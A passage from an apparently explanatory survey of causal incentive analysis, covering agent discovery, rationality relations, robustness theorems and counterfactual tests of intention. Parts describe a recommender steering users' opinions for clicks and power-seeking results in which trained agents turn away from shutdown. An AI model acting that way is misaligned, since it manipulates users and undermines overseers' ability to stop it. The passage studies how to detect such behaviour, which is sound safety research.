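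Differences between training runs can produce false arrows. Suppose 90% of runs produce a mouse that always goes right, and the rest produce one that always goes left. The experimenter trains one mouse in a maze with white walls and another in a maze with grey walls, and the colour has no effect on anything. The two mice will behave differently with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If they do, watching each for 1,000 trials will make the effect of the colour look certain, but the experiment contains only one independent observation per colour, so the experimenter needs to train more mice.

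The same kind of variation can make the algorithm miss an agent. To check that an edge is terminal, the experimenter makes the mouse's position independent of its choice, so that both choices are equally good. Suppose each training run then settles on left or right at random. A mouse trained with the cheese on the left and one trained with it on the right will choose differently half the time. The algorithm treats that difference as a response without a purpose and removes the terminal edge, so the diagram no longer contains an agent.

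The number of tests adds to the problem. The maze has six variables, including mechanisms, so there are 30 possible arrows, 23 of which are absent. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, testing every absent arrow once produces more than one false arrow on average.

### Frozen policies and adaptation in context

A policy that can no longer learn usually cannot respond to a mechanism intervention, so Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent but generally not the policy it produces. An experimenter must therefore train a new policy for each version of the environment.

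The resulting arrows describe what training adapts to, so reading them as predictions about a deployed policy can be misleading. If a mouse is trained on ordinary ice and its policy is then fixed, it will keep going to the right after the ice reverses, even though the graph has an arrow from the ice to its decision rule.

Kenton and colleagues argue that the training process should be included because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. In the discussion of their post, one of them applies the same argument to a spinal reflex, reasoning that it inherits its agency from evolution because it would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. The author contrasts the reflex with "proper agents", such as people, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but describes the idea as half-developed.

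Some models can also adapt without retraining. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues note in *Agency from a causal perspective* that people can teach language models some things in the prompt. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) reports that agents trained only on passive data could experiment in a new situation to adapt to it. It also reports that language models trained only to predict the next word could generalise strategies for causal experiments from a few examples with explanations.

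Suppose a language model with fixed weights plays the mouse for 20 trials in one conversation. If its first few moves take it in the opposite direction from the one it chose, it may start choosing left. An experimenter who reverses the ice for the whole conversation and records only the later choices would find an arrow from the ice to the decision rule. This repeats the bandit construction, with the earlier conversation in place of training.

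Another experimenter might treat the conversation so far as something the model observes before it chooses. The decision rule is then a fixed function from conversations to choices, and reversing the ice does not change it. Both experimenters describe the model's behaviour correctly, as one would expect from Abel and colleagues' argument. The first experimenter's description is better for predicting how a deployed model will react to a change, because it covers the kind of adaptation that can happen after deployment.

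A system's adapting to one change is little evidence that it will adapt to another. A fixed policy that always heads for visible cheese will follow the cheese when it moves. When the ice reverses, the same policy still heads for the cheese but reaches it only 25% of the time.

Roman Leventov, a commenter on the forum post, objects that the method treats mechanisms as fixed within each interaction. An agent that can reflect may change its policy after a single event, and other agents may anticipate this. As a partial answer, MacDermott and colleagues suggest making mechanism interventions at different timescales and measuring how quickly the system adapts. For a language model, the experimenter could make one change that lasts for a conversation and another for a training run.

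### A recommender scored on predicted clicks

Kenton and colleagues, including Everitt, use mechanism variables to correct the 2021 incentives paper's claim that the redesigned recommender has no instrumental control incentive on the opinions it influences. They say the claim may give false reassurance, depending on where the click-prediction model came from.

In the invented numbers, the redesign was meant to give the polarising post a score of 0.55, below the neutral post's 0.60. But suppose the company fits the click model to its past data, as Kenton and colleagues say is common. The users in that data clicked after the post had shifted their opinions, so the fitted model predicts 0.65. The recommender then shows everyone the polarising post, as it did before the redesign.

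If the post had never shifted anyone's opinion, the prediction from the data would have been 0.55, and the recommender would have chosen the neutral post. Its policy therefore depends on how users respond to influence. In the mechanism graph, arrows run from the mechanism for influenced opinions to the mechanism for predicted clicks, and from there to the decision rule.

The ordinary diagram is the same whether or not the company fits the model to such data. Once the click model exists, shifting a particular user's opinion does not change that user's predicted clicks, so by definition there is still no instrumental control incentive. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the recommender still influences users in a goal-directed way, because it adapts to how they respond. The company would see the same shift in opinions that the redesign was meant to prevent, even if some readers find "goal-directed"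 too strong for a system that gets no extra reward when a particular user changes their mind.

Kenton and colleagues say the 2021 authors probably had a different procedure in mind for predicting clicks. The diagram alone can't show which procedure a company uses. Leventov describes a version without the problem, in which a fixed formula converts the strength of the user's preference into a predicted click rate. He would also draw the fitted version differently, because he considers the model of the user's opinions to be a mechanism already.

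From this example, Kenton and colleagues derive a condition for trusting the graphical criteria. Only the mechanisms of decisions may have incoming arrows from other mechanisms. So if someone changes how one part of the environment works, the rest must keep working as before. Physical laws often meet this condition. For example, the relation between altitude and temperature stays the same if we move from a flat country to a mountainous one.

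Kenton and colleagues consider the condition reasonable in many cases, because causal modellers often assume that mechanisms are independent. It is harder to meet in diagrams of machine learning systems, where one component often learns from data that another produces. For example, a reward model fitted to people's ratings breaks the condition if the diagram also includes how those people form their judgements. Even when a diagram meets the condition, the graphical conclusions apply only to optimal policies. Kenton and colleagues leave it to future work to extend the criteria to mechanisms that depend on each other.

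### Christiano's actor-critic objection

Paul Christiano questioned the reliability of incentive analysis in a private exchange in 2019. His example was an actor-critic system, in which a critic estimates the reward for each action and an actor chooses actions based on those estimates. In an apparently reasonable diagram that treats only the critic as an agent, neither the state of the world nor the reward lies on the path from the critic's decision to its utility. An analyst would therefore conclude that the system is not trying to influence either of them. Kenton and colleagues agree with Christiano that this conclusion would be wrong.

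In their model, the critic's utility increases as its estimate gets closer to the actual reward. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the action the actor takes. In this system, the algorithm finds two agents with different utilities.

In a mouse made up of an actor and a critic, the critic estimates a value of 0.70 for going right on ordinary ice and 0.30 for going left, so the actor goes right. If the ice's effect reverses but the critic's estimates stay the same, the actor still goes right, which shows that there is no direct arrow from the ice to the actor's rule. If the critic can learn again, its estimates become 0.30 and 0.70, and the actor goes left. The ice affects the actor only through the critic, but the actor and critic together adapt as an ordinary optimal mouse would.

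Checking the condition for trusting the graphical criteria would have shown that the diagram was faulty. The diagram treats the actor as part of the environment, even though an arrow runs from the critic's decision rule to the actor's mechanism.

The analyst still can't get a usable answer from the corrected diagram. The 2021 definition of an instrumental control incentive covers a single agent, and Kenton and colleagues write that a new concept would be needed for the influence that an actor and a critic exert jointly. As a workaround, the modeller can leave out some variables and treat the whole system as one agent. The diagram then admits an instrumental control incentive on both the state and the reward, which matches intuition. Leventov also prefers a single-agent model, with the critic as part of the actor's mechanism.

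Kenton and colleagues consider both the two-agent and the one-agent diagrams accurate. The algorithm takes the modeller's variables as given, so it does not determine which diagram to use. An analyst who uses the detailed version could still miss the influence on the state and the reward, this time because they lack a suitable definition.

### Applications to trained systems

A limited search found no published case of anyone running the full algorithm on a trained neural network, including a language model. The tutorial *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) includes an "application" to a network whose developers interpret its internals and give it feedback. The tutorial draws mechanisms for the network's internals, its behaviour and people's preferences, and marks possible instrumental control incentives, but presents no experiment. MacDermott and colleagues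 list measuring goal-directedness in language models as future work.

According to *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025), sophisticated real-world benchmarks mainly measure how often an AI agent completes its tasks. Benchmarks of long-term coherence show agents failing to behave consistently, but offer no framework for measuring agency separately from intelligence.

The lack of applications would probably not trouble Kenton and colleagues. One of them writes in the forum discussion that an algorithm for listing all the agents in an environment is "not possible, at least not yet". This author considers the method valuable mainly because someone could run the experiment in principle, which makes claims about agents more precise.

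One obstacle is the number of training runs required. Even if the experimenter already knows which arrows to look for, the maze needs at least seven conditions: the original maze, one with reversed ice, one with moved cheese, and two for each of the cut links. If training runs vary as much as the softmax mouse's choices do, the experiment would need 100 runs per condition, or 700 in total. That is easy for a toy maze but unrealistic for a large language model. Testing how a finished model adapts within a conversation takes much less compute, but it can't show what the training process would have adapted to.

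Some experiments are impossible. To test the redesigned recommender fully, a company would need to refit the click model and retrain the recommender on users whose opinions respond differently to posts. It could simulate such users, but the result would then depend on how it had programmed them. More generally, Leventov considers a mechanism a product of the modeller's imagination if nobody can intervene on it and it can be observed only through the variable it controls.

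## Replacing optimality with weaker assumptions about behaviour

An analyst who doesn't assume that a system behaves optimally needs some other assumption about its behaviour to draw any conclusions about it. One option is to specify how the system chooses its policy. Another is to assume that the policy's expected utility falls short of the optimum by at most some specified amount.

### Rationality relations

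Hammond, Fox and colleagues take the first option in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, which applies mechanism variables to games with several agents. For each decision, the modeller supplies a *rationality relation*, which lists the decision rules the agent might adopt given the settings of the other mechanisms. The list must contain at least one rule.

Best response is the relation that lists every rule with the highest expected utility. A relation could instead list every rule within ε of the highest, to represent an agent that accepts a good enough rule. Hammond and colleagues note that a relation could also list the rules that minimise expected utility, although few people would consider choosing those rules rational.

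A set of decision rules, one for each decision, is a *rational outcome* if each rule is on its relation's list given the other rules. When each agent makes one decision and plays a best response, the rational outcomes are the game's Nash equilibria. A game may have many rational outcomes or none, so a question about it has a set of answers.

In the running example, a worker is either hard-working or lazy and decides whether to go to university. A firm's hiring system then decides whether to hire the worker based only on the worker's education. A job adds 5 to the worker's utility, while university subtracts 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker. Suppose half of all workers are hard-working, and the firm learns that a lottery now sends a random half of all workers to university.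 Education is then unrelated to temperament, and hiring an applicant is worth 1 more to the firm on average than rejecting them. A best-responding firm therefore hires everyone, and the worker's expected utility is 4.25.

If the firm is only assumed to score within 0.2 of its best (a variation that is not in the paper), it may turn away up to a fifth of applicants. The worker's expected utility could then be from 3.25 to 4.25. This weaker assumption is easier to believe than best response, but it gives a range of utilities instead of a single value.

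### Other relations in the maze

The next table applies several relations to the mouse on ordinary and reversed ice, again with arithmetic that does not come from the paper.

| Relation | How often it may choose right on ordinary ice | On reversed ice | Must its rule change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | Always | Never | Yes |
| Regret at most 0.10 | At least 75% | At most 25% | Yes |
| Regret at most 0.25 | At least 37.5% | At most 62.5% | No |
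| Regret at most 0.50 | Any | Any | No |
| Credits reward to the move it made | Always | Always | No |

With a limit of 0.25, the list of allowed rules changes when the ice reverses, but flipping a coin is on both lists. The lists stop overlapping only when the limit is below 0.20, and then every mouse that follows an allowed rule has to change its behaviour when the ice reverses.

Hammond and colleagues draw an edge from a mechanism to a decision rule if changing that mechanism alone can change the list. There is an edge from the ice under every regret limit in the table, because even at 0.50, the list for ice that always makes the mouse slip differs from the list for ice that never does. There is no such edge for the mouse in the last row.

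For best responses, an analyst can find the possible edges with a d-separation test on the original graph. A mechanism passes the test if it can affect the probabilities of the agent's utilities given its decision and observations, or the probabilities of the observations themselves. The second condition is needed because a best response can include any choice in situations that never arise. For example, if every worker is hard-working, any plan for lazy workers can be part of a best response, so the share of hard workers affects which rules are best responses. The edge representing this effect disappears if the relation also requires a sensible choice in situations with probability zero. An analyst concerned about inputs that training never covers, such as the unused gender code, therefore has to decide which version of optimality they mean.

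For other rationality relations, Hammond and colleagues suggest identifying which probabilities determine the list of allowed decision rules, then testing which mechanisms can affect those probabilities. A rule's regret depends only on the probabilities that matter for best response, so a limit on regret adds no new ones to test. An edge ruled out for best-responding agents is therefore also ruled out for agents with bounded regret.

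This doesn't hold for every relation. Suppose a bell rings when the mouse reaches the right-hand square, and the bell has no effect on the cheese. The best-response test rules out an edge from the bell's mechanism to the decision rule. But a mouse that has learned to seek the bell will go left if someone moves the bell to the left-hand square. This mouse's decision rule has an incoming edge from the bell's mechanism but not from the cheese's, so the best-response test gets both wrong.

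Even a correctly missing edge means only that the bell doesn't change which rules are allowed. The mouse may still respond to the bell. With a regret limit of 0.10, for example, it could always choose right when the bell is quiet and choose right 75% of the time when it is loud, because both rules are allowed in either case. Kenton and colleagues avoid this problem in their method for discovering agents by assuming best responses with fixed tie-breaking.

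An analyst can use a rationality relation to adapt the incentive definitions to imperfect agents, replacing "every optimal policy" with "every policy the relation allows". For example, the relation could allow every policy whose regret is below some limit, though this has the drawback already noted for control incentives. The framework doesn't specify which relation a given training method satisfies. That has to come from results about the method, such as Langlois and Everitt's proof that Q-learning ignores a supervisor's modifications.

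### Low regret in many environments

Richens and Everitt take the second option in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They ask what an agent must have learned if its regret stays below a bound δ when its environment changes. The agent is told what has changed and has to choose a good policy without retraining.

The bound has to hold for a very large set of changes, including every *local intervention*, which alters a variable in a way that doesn't depend on any other variable, and every random mixture of local interventions. Richens and Everitt also assume that the best policy depends on the environment, and that whoever studies the agent knows its utility function. Finally, the agent's decision must not affect any part of the environment that matters for utility, a condition met by diagnosing a patient but not by moving through a maze.

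Under these assumptions, the policies of an agent with no regret provably determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all variables upstream of utility. The exceptions are finely tuned models, such as one where a variable changes the spread of utility but never its average.

The proof finds the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose the mouse stays outside the maze and bets on which square holds the cheese, winning 1 if it is correct. (This example is not from the paper.) The cheese is normally on the right with probability 0.9, and we want to recover that number from the bets. We tell the mouse that the cheese will be placed as usual with probability *q*, and on the left otherwise. Betting right then wins with probability 0.9*q*, and betting left wins with probability 1 − 0.9*q*. A mouse with no regret switches from left to right when *q* reaches about 0.556. The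 normal probability that the cheese is on the right equals 1/(2*q*) at the switching point, which gives 0.9.

If the mouse's regret can be as high as 0.05, it may switch anywhere between *q* = 0.528 and *q* = 0.583, so our estimate could be anything from 0.857 to 0.947. If its regret is at most 0.01, the estimate must fall between 0.891 and 0.909. Richens and Everitt prove that the error generally grows in proportion to the regret bound δ when δ is small.

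When optimality is relaxed, weak causal relations are the first that an agent no longer has to learn. Suppose opening a door raises the probability that the cheese is on the right from 0.90 to 0.91. A mouse that always switches at *q* = 0.552 keeps its regret below 0.01 whether the door is open or closed, so it need not have learned that the door affects where the cheese is.

Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that a causal model with small errors is enough to find policies with proportionally small regret. They test the extraction method on simulated data from 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden binary variables and a choice between two decisions. They compare the extracted models with random guesses as the regret bound loosens. The test checks the mathematics in small models and does not involve a large trained system.

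The theorem also limits what training can achieve. A correlation between two variables usually doesn't show which one causes the other. If the training data don't determine the direction of causation, no training method can guarantee low regret under every intervention on the two variables. Few trained policies are likely to fully meet the theorem's condition. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes have to learn less about their environment.

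### Many goals in one environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. A goal is either a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, such as reaching one state and then taking a certain action in another, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's *failure rate* is at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. δ is a proportion, unlike a limit on regret.

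The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent. Its rules never change, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent does not randomise. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy determines the probability P of each transition between states to within

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose the icy squares form a ring, so that the mouse can keep moving, and it moves as it chose with probability 0.75. The formula then gives these limits on the error:

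| Greatest number of subgoals | Failure rate 0 | Failure rate 0.5 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Even an agent that often fails must encode an accurate model if it pursues long enough sequences of subgoals. With up to 1,001 subgoals, an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must still encode the slipperiness of the ice to within 0.06.

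In the proof, we give the agent a choice between two goals it can't pursue together and observe which one it starts on. For example, we might let the mouse choose between slipping at most *k* times in 100 moves and slipping more than *k* times. The value of *k* at which a good mouse changes its choice shows roughly how often it slips.

The coin-flipping mouse, which met the condition for a control incentive without pursuing anything, does badly on this test. If the goal is a single move in a specified direction, it succeeds with probability 0.50, compared with 0.75 for the best mouse. If the goal is ten specified moves in a row, it succeeds less than 2% as often as the best mouse.

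Rare events are an exception. For a transition with probability 0.001, the error limit for an agent with no failures and up to 101 subgoals is about 0.0045, which is larger than the probability itself. The agent could act as if the transition never happened and still be within the limit. So a designer can't use the theorem to determine whether a system understands a rare shutdown signal.

The theorem also does not apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of their first action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal without its policy revealing anything about the value of any transition probability. The theorem is therefore a poor fit for a recommender trained on single clicks.

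Their experiment used an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and the agent learned from records of random behaviour. At every training length and goal length they tested, the agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no useful bound. A simplified version of their extraction method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. As the agent became able to handle longer goals, the error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, the same rate as in the formula. This suggests that good average performance may be enough to recover the transition probabilities, at least in a small random environment.

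Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals. For example, if two variables change at the same moment, an agent can plan well for any goal without knowing which causes the other. It needs to know the direction only if someone may intervene on one of them.

They also acknowledge that the theorem shows only that a policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. The theorem doesn't cover environments the agent can only partly observe. A limited search for later work found one continuation, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), which claims to extend the result to partial observability and stochasticity.

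### Predicting behaviour from outside

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how far an observer who has watched a system in one environment can predict what it will do in another. They begin by assuming that the system maximises expected utility according to its own causal model, which may differ from reality but must correctly predict the effects of every decision in the observed environment. They also assume that the observer has data on every decision, for example because the system explored before settling on a policy.

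In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. In the observed population, treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so the AI prefers treatment 1. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40% of the original patients had naturally.

Among those 40%, treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time. But the observer can't tell what the AI expects for the other 60% once the drug changes their blood pressure. One model that fits the data predicts that treatment 1 will work for 80% of patients on the drug and treatment 0 for 20%. Another that fits equally well predicts 40% for treatment 1 and 80% for treatment 0. The AI would choose treatment 1 if it had the first model and treatment 0 if it had the second.

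To rule a treatment out, the observer has to show that the other one looks better in every model that fits the data. The worst case for treatment 1 is that it fails for all the patients whose blood pressure the drug changes, while treatment 0 works for all of them. Its advantage is then 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4. Bellot and colleagues calculate how this worst case changes under weaker assumptions:

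| Assumption about the AI | Worst-case advantage of treatment 1 | Worst-case advantage of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Its beliefs match the data exactly | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Its beliefs may differ from the data by up to 0.1 (total variation distance) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It pursues a proxy that is satisfied in at least 90% of successful cases | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| It pursues a proxy with no known relation to success | −1 | −1 |

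None of these numbers is positive, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Prediction is easier when the new conditions were already common. If 90% of the original patients had the blood pressure that the drug produces, and treatment 1 worked for all of those patients and treatment 0 for two-thirds of them, the worst-case advantage of treatment 1 would be 0.9 − (0.6 + 0.1) = 0.2. An AI that maximises expected utility would then be certain not to choose treatment 0. (These last figures are invented.)

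Bellot and colleagues extend the result to systems that reliably reject an option only if another is better by more than λ. The prediction then requires a worst-case advantage greater than λ, rather than greater than zero. In the invented example, the prediction still holds if λ is 0.1 but fails if λ is 0.25.

Observing the system in several environments or knowing part of the causal structure narrows the predictions. But if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, not what, the observer cannot rule out any decision, however much data they have from the original environment.

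Beliefs about fairness are even harder to infer. Bellot and colleagues say an AI believes a decision is fair if, under the AI's own model, changing a person's protected attribute would leave expected utility the same. This definition differs from the counterfactual fairness of a policy, which concerns whether the decision itself would change. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with the AI believing the decision is fair, and also with it believing the decision is very unfair.

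Behaviour reveals somewhat more about harm. In the medical example, the data imply that the AI believes treatment 1 fails between 0% and 40% of patients whom treatment 0 would have helped. All these illustrations use a model with five equally likely types of patient, so they show how the bounds work, but not how well anyone could predict a deployed system.

### From regret bounds back to incentives

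These theorems do support one conclusion much like a response incentive, because low regret in two environments can require different behaviour in each. Similarly, the observer in the invented medical case can conclude that the AI must switch treatments if it used treatment 0 before the change and the bound rules that treatment out afterwards.

This conclusion rests on a stronger assumption than low average regret. In the earlier stop-command example, a policy that ignores every command has an average regret of only 0.02. But if we treat the episodes with a command as a separate environment, the same policy has a regret of 1 in that environment. A regret limit of 0.1 in each environment would force the system to obey at least 90% of commands, however rarely they occur. A developer can apply the same idea by reporting scores separately for each condition.

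The theorems also assume that the agent learns of the change. Richens and Everitt's agent receives a description of it, and Bellot and colleagues' agent updates its model. A frozen policy can get this information only through its inputs.

The results have much less bearing on instrumental control incentives. Richens and Everitt's theorem excludes decisions that affect utility through the environment, so it does not cover any model with a control incentive on an environment variable. They expect the proof to extend to such models, but its conclusion would still be about what the agent has learned. Richens and colleagues do allow the agent to act on its environment, but a policy that encodes how posts change opinions and how opinions change clicks might never change opinions to get clicks. For example, the recommender that always shows the neutral post would remain neutral even if its designers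 could extract an accurate model of persuasion from it.

Suppose a diagram shows an unwanted route to utility. If the system can achieve many long sequences of goals in that environment, and the route doesn't depend on rare events, the theorems make it hard to argue that the system probably doesn't know about the route. They don't show whether the system's policy takes it.

### A parallel in work on power-seeking

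Research on power-seeking has also moved from optimality to weaker assumptions. Turner and colleagues' *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proves that, in many environments where an agent can be shut down, the optimal policies for most reward functions keep more options open. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with *retargetability*, which means roughly that changing a parameter such as the goal can redirect the agent from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. For example, a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A for 1 and B for anything else is retargetable. It chooses B for five of the six numbers, although it optimises nothing. A rule that always chooses A is not retargetable. Krakovna and Kramár, in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), consider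 a trained agent that faces shutdown in a new situation. They show that swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and a state the agent can revisit leaves every reward in training unchanged, and that with a high enough discount factor the swap can turn the agent away from shutdown. These results cover far more systems than the original theorem, but they are about most goals or parameters, and training may not pick among those evenly. Retargetability also can't replace optimality in an incentive analysis, which holds the goal fixed and considers every optimal policy for it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) adds that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power, in which case a general tendency to seek power doesn't help to predict its choice. Predictions are likely to be better, according to the paper, for agents that have a chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute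 power.

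## Measuring intention and goal-directedness in a given policy

Researchers can examine a trained policy directly, without assuming how training chose it. They have proposed formal tests of a policy's purpose. Some tests look for intention, meaning the outcomes that give an agent its reason for acting. Others measure goal-directedness, meaning how well a goal predicts the policy's behaviour.

### Intention as a counterfactual test

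*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention for an agent with beliefs about how the world works and a utility function over outcomes. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) adapts the definition to structural causal influence models and applies it to trained systems.

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intends to get the money but doesn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knows the fire will destroy it.

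The formal test compares the agent's policy π with a *reference policy* π̂ that it could have followed instead. The agent intends to affect a set of variables Y if

EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂, with Y as it would be under π)

and no smaller set satisfies the inequality. In other words, once Y is guaranteed, the alternative is at least as good. The definition uses sets because an agent may have several reasons. Alice might give to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to save tax. If one of these benefits were guaranteed, the others might still be reason enough to give. Requiring the smallest set keeps out side effects such as the charity's newsletter.

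Ward and colleagues also let the guarantee apply only in certain circumstances. They describe a recommender that earns utility when a user watches, and earns the most when the user happens to fall asleep with the app running. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intending a particular outcome, an agent intends the best outcome it considers possible, so the recommender intends only the watching that happens while the user is asleep, which it can't influence. Ward and colleagues' version gives the opposite answer. They prove that, in the agent's own model, its decision is a cause of every outcome it intentionally brings about.

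### The recommender under the test

With the invented click rates, the recommender that always shows the polarising post doesn't intend to shift opinions, according to the test. If opinions were guaranteed to shift whichever post it showed, the neutral post would still get a click rate of only 0.60, compared with 0.65 for the polarising one, so the recommender wouldn't switch. This result is surprising because the recommender would have chosen the neutral post without the shift.

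The result would change if users with shifted opinions clicked on everything more often. If they clicked the neutral post with probability 0.66, a guaranteed shift would make the neutral post the better choice, and the recommender would count as intending the shift. The formal test detects a reason only if the outcome would also be useful under the alternative policy, and with the original numbers the shift is useful only in combination with the polarising post.

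Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's informal summary is that an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome. An action can make no difference because the outcome happens anyway or because it never happens, and the summary doesn't specify which. The recommender would change its choice only if the outcome never happened, so someone testing for manipulation should try blocking the outcome as well as guaranteeing it.

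The test does work for the post that keeps users awake and loses clicks as a result. The recommender has an instrumental control incentive on tiredness, but it doesn't intend to tire anyone, because it would have no reason to switch to the dull post if users were guaranteed to be tired.

### Choosing the reference policy

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use an example to show how much depends on the reference. An agent can save George, save both Tom and Jim, or do nothing. Saving Tom and Jim would ruin the agent's new shoes. The agent assigns a utility of 10 to each life saved, −10.5 to ruining the shoes, and −1 to the effort of any rescue. Saving George therefore has a utility of 9 and saving Tom and Jim has a utility of 8.5, so the agent saves George.

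The agent intends only to save George when its action is compared with doing nothing. When the alternative is saving Tom and Jim, it also intends to protect its shoes, because it would have saved Tom and Jim if the shoes were safe. An auditor who used only the first comparison would miss the intention to protect the shoes.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using a natural default, what society would regard as the moral choice, or both as the reference. They accept that people may disagree about the right one. For a recommender, candidates might include showing posts in date order and running the previous version of the algorithm, and we could infer different intentions depending on which we use.

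Which outcomes count as intended also depends on the variables the modeller includes. In another of their examples, a student studies to get good grades, which lead to a job, and values both. The definition implies that the student intends to get the grades but not the job, because guaranteeing the grades also guarantees the job. If the modeller adds a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring, the definition implies that the student intends to get the job as well.

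### Where optimality remains

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner openly assume that the agent maximises expected utility, which they need to work out what it would have done otherwise. The test for intending to affect a variable doesn't explicitly require an optimal policy, but the condition that no smaller set will do partly restores that requirement. If π̂ is as good as π with nothing guaranteed, the empty set is enough, and π reveals no intention. A policy therefore has to score strictly better than its reference to intend anything.

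In the maze, a mouse that always goes left earns 0.30, and it intends nothing when the reference policy is a coin flip, which earns 0.50. But if "always left" is the reference policy, a coin-flipping mouse intends to affect its position, because a mouse that always goes left would also earn 0.50 if its position were fixed to what the coin flip would have produced. With a weak reference policy, a mouse can therefore count as having intentions when it isn't pursuing anything. At the other extreme, if Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's reference set contains every alternative, only an agent whose policy beats all the others can intend anything. This is stricter than ordinary optimality, which allows ties.

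Ward and colleagues prove that no policy, optimal or not, intentionally causes any outcome of a variable unless the diagram has a directed path from the decision through that variable to utility. This is the same graphical criterion as for instrumental control incentives. If there is such a path, the intention is present in some model that fits the diagram, but it may be absent from a particular model, as in the recommender example.

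Beliefs are a harder problem because the definition uses the agent's own model of the world, which nobody can yet read reliably from a neural network. In an old philosophical example, a man on his way to kill his uncle accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He didn't intend to kill the pedestrian, because in his own model they were different people.

Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural definition that uses neither the agent's beliefs nor its utility. A tester guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, and no smaller guarantee would have had the same effect, the agent *behaviourally intends* the outcome.

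Ward and colleagues prove that their two definitions of intention agree if the agent is optimal under every intervention and departs from the reference policy only for a strict gain. The result therefore still assumes optimality, in a more demanding form similar to the best responses that Kenton and colleagues require. Both conditions can fail in practice. A mouse that is certain to get the cheese whichever way it goes has no reason to go right, but it may do so out of habit, and the tester would then conclude that it never intended to get the cheese. If a system reacts to irrelevant changes, the tester may instead attribute an intention that the system lacks. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that, under their behavioural definition, any system that adapts may count as having intentions.

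### Applying the test to trained systems

Ward and colleagues first apply the behavioural test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs right to collect a coin at the end of the level. Reinforcement learning agents trained on the standard game learned to run to the end, and ignored the coin when researchers put it elsewhere. They kept running even when the coin was directly in front of them, so getting the coin was not their reason for running. Agents trained with the coin in varied places changed course to collect it, and stopped heading for the end when they didn't need to go there to get it. By the behavioural definition, these agents intended to get the coin.

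A full test would have to consider every set of outcomes that includes getting the coin. The number of sets grows quickly with the number of variables, and ten variables have 1,023 non-empty sets. Ward and colleagues call the full test infeasible and draw the weaker conclusion that the coin alone was not a sufficient reason for the standard agent's policy.

Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, by adding a sentence to the prompt that guaranteed some outcome and checking whether the meaning of the reply changed. When a user described a heart attack and asked about aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to seek medical help.

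In another demonstration, they instructed the model to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit, stopped once the user said the word, and kept hinting when the user said "apple" instead. When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first steered the user towards saying "monkey".

The definition gives the wrong result in their last example. GPT-4 translated a French text containing instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Read literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named it, in which case it resembles the man who ran over his uncle. Or the added sentence may have changed the balance between being helpful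 and avoiding harm.

A control prompt could help separate these effects from intention. If the model also refuses when the user names C-4 and says that they *don't* know how to make it, the refusal does not depend on the guaranteed outcome. The ambulance example needs a similar control, since having an ambulance on its way also makes it safer to discuss aspirin.

Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 is roughly optimal across many situations because it adapts to prompts and handles a wide range of tasks, but they concede in their conclusion that it is unclear how far language models meet the optimality assumption. Their exchanges with GPT-4 are demonstrations, with no rates over repeated trials, so they show how someone might run the test more than what GPT-4 intends.

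### Goal-directedness as predictability

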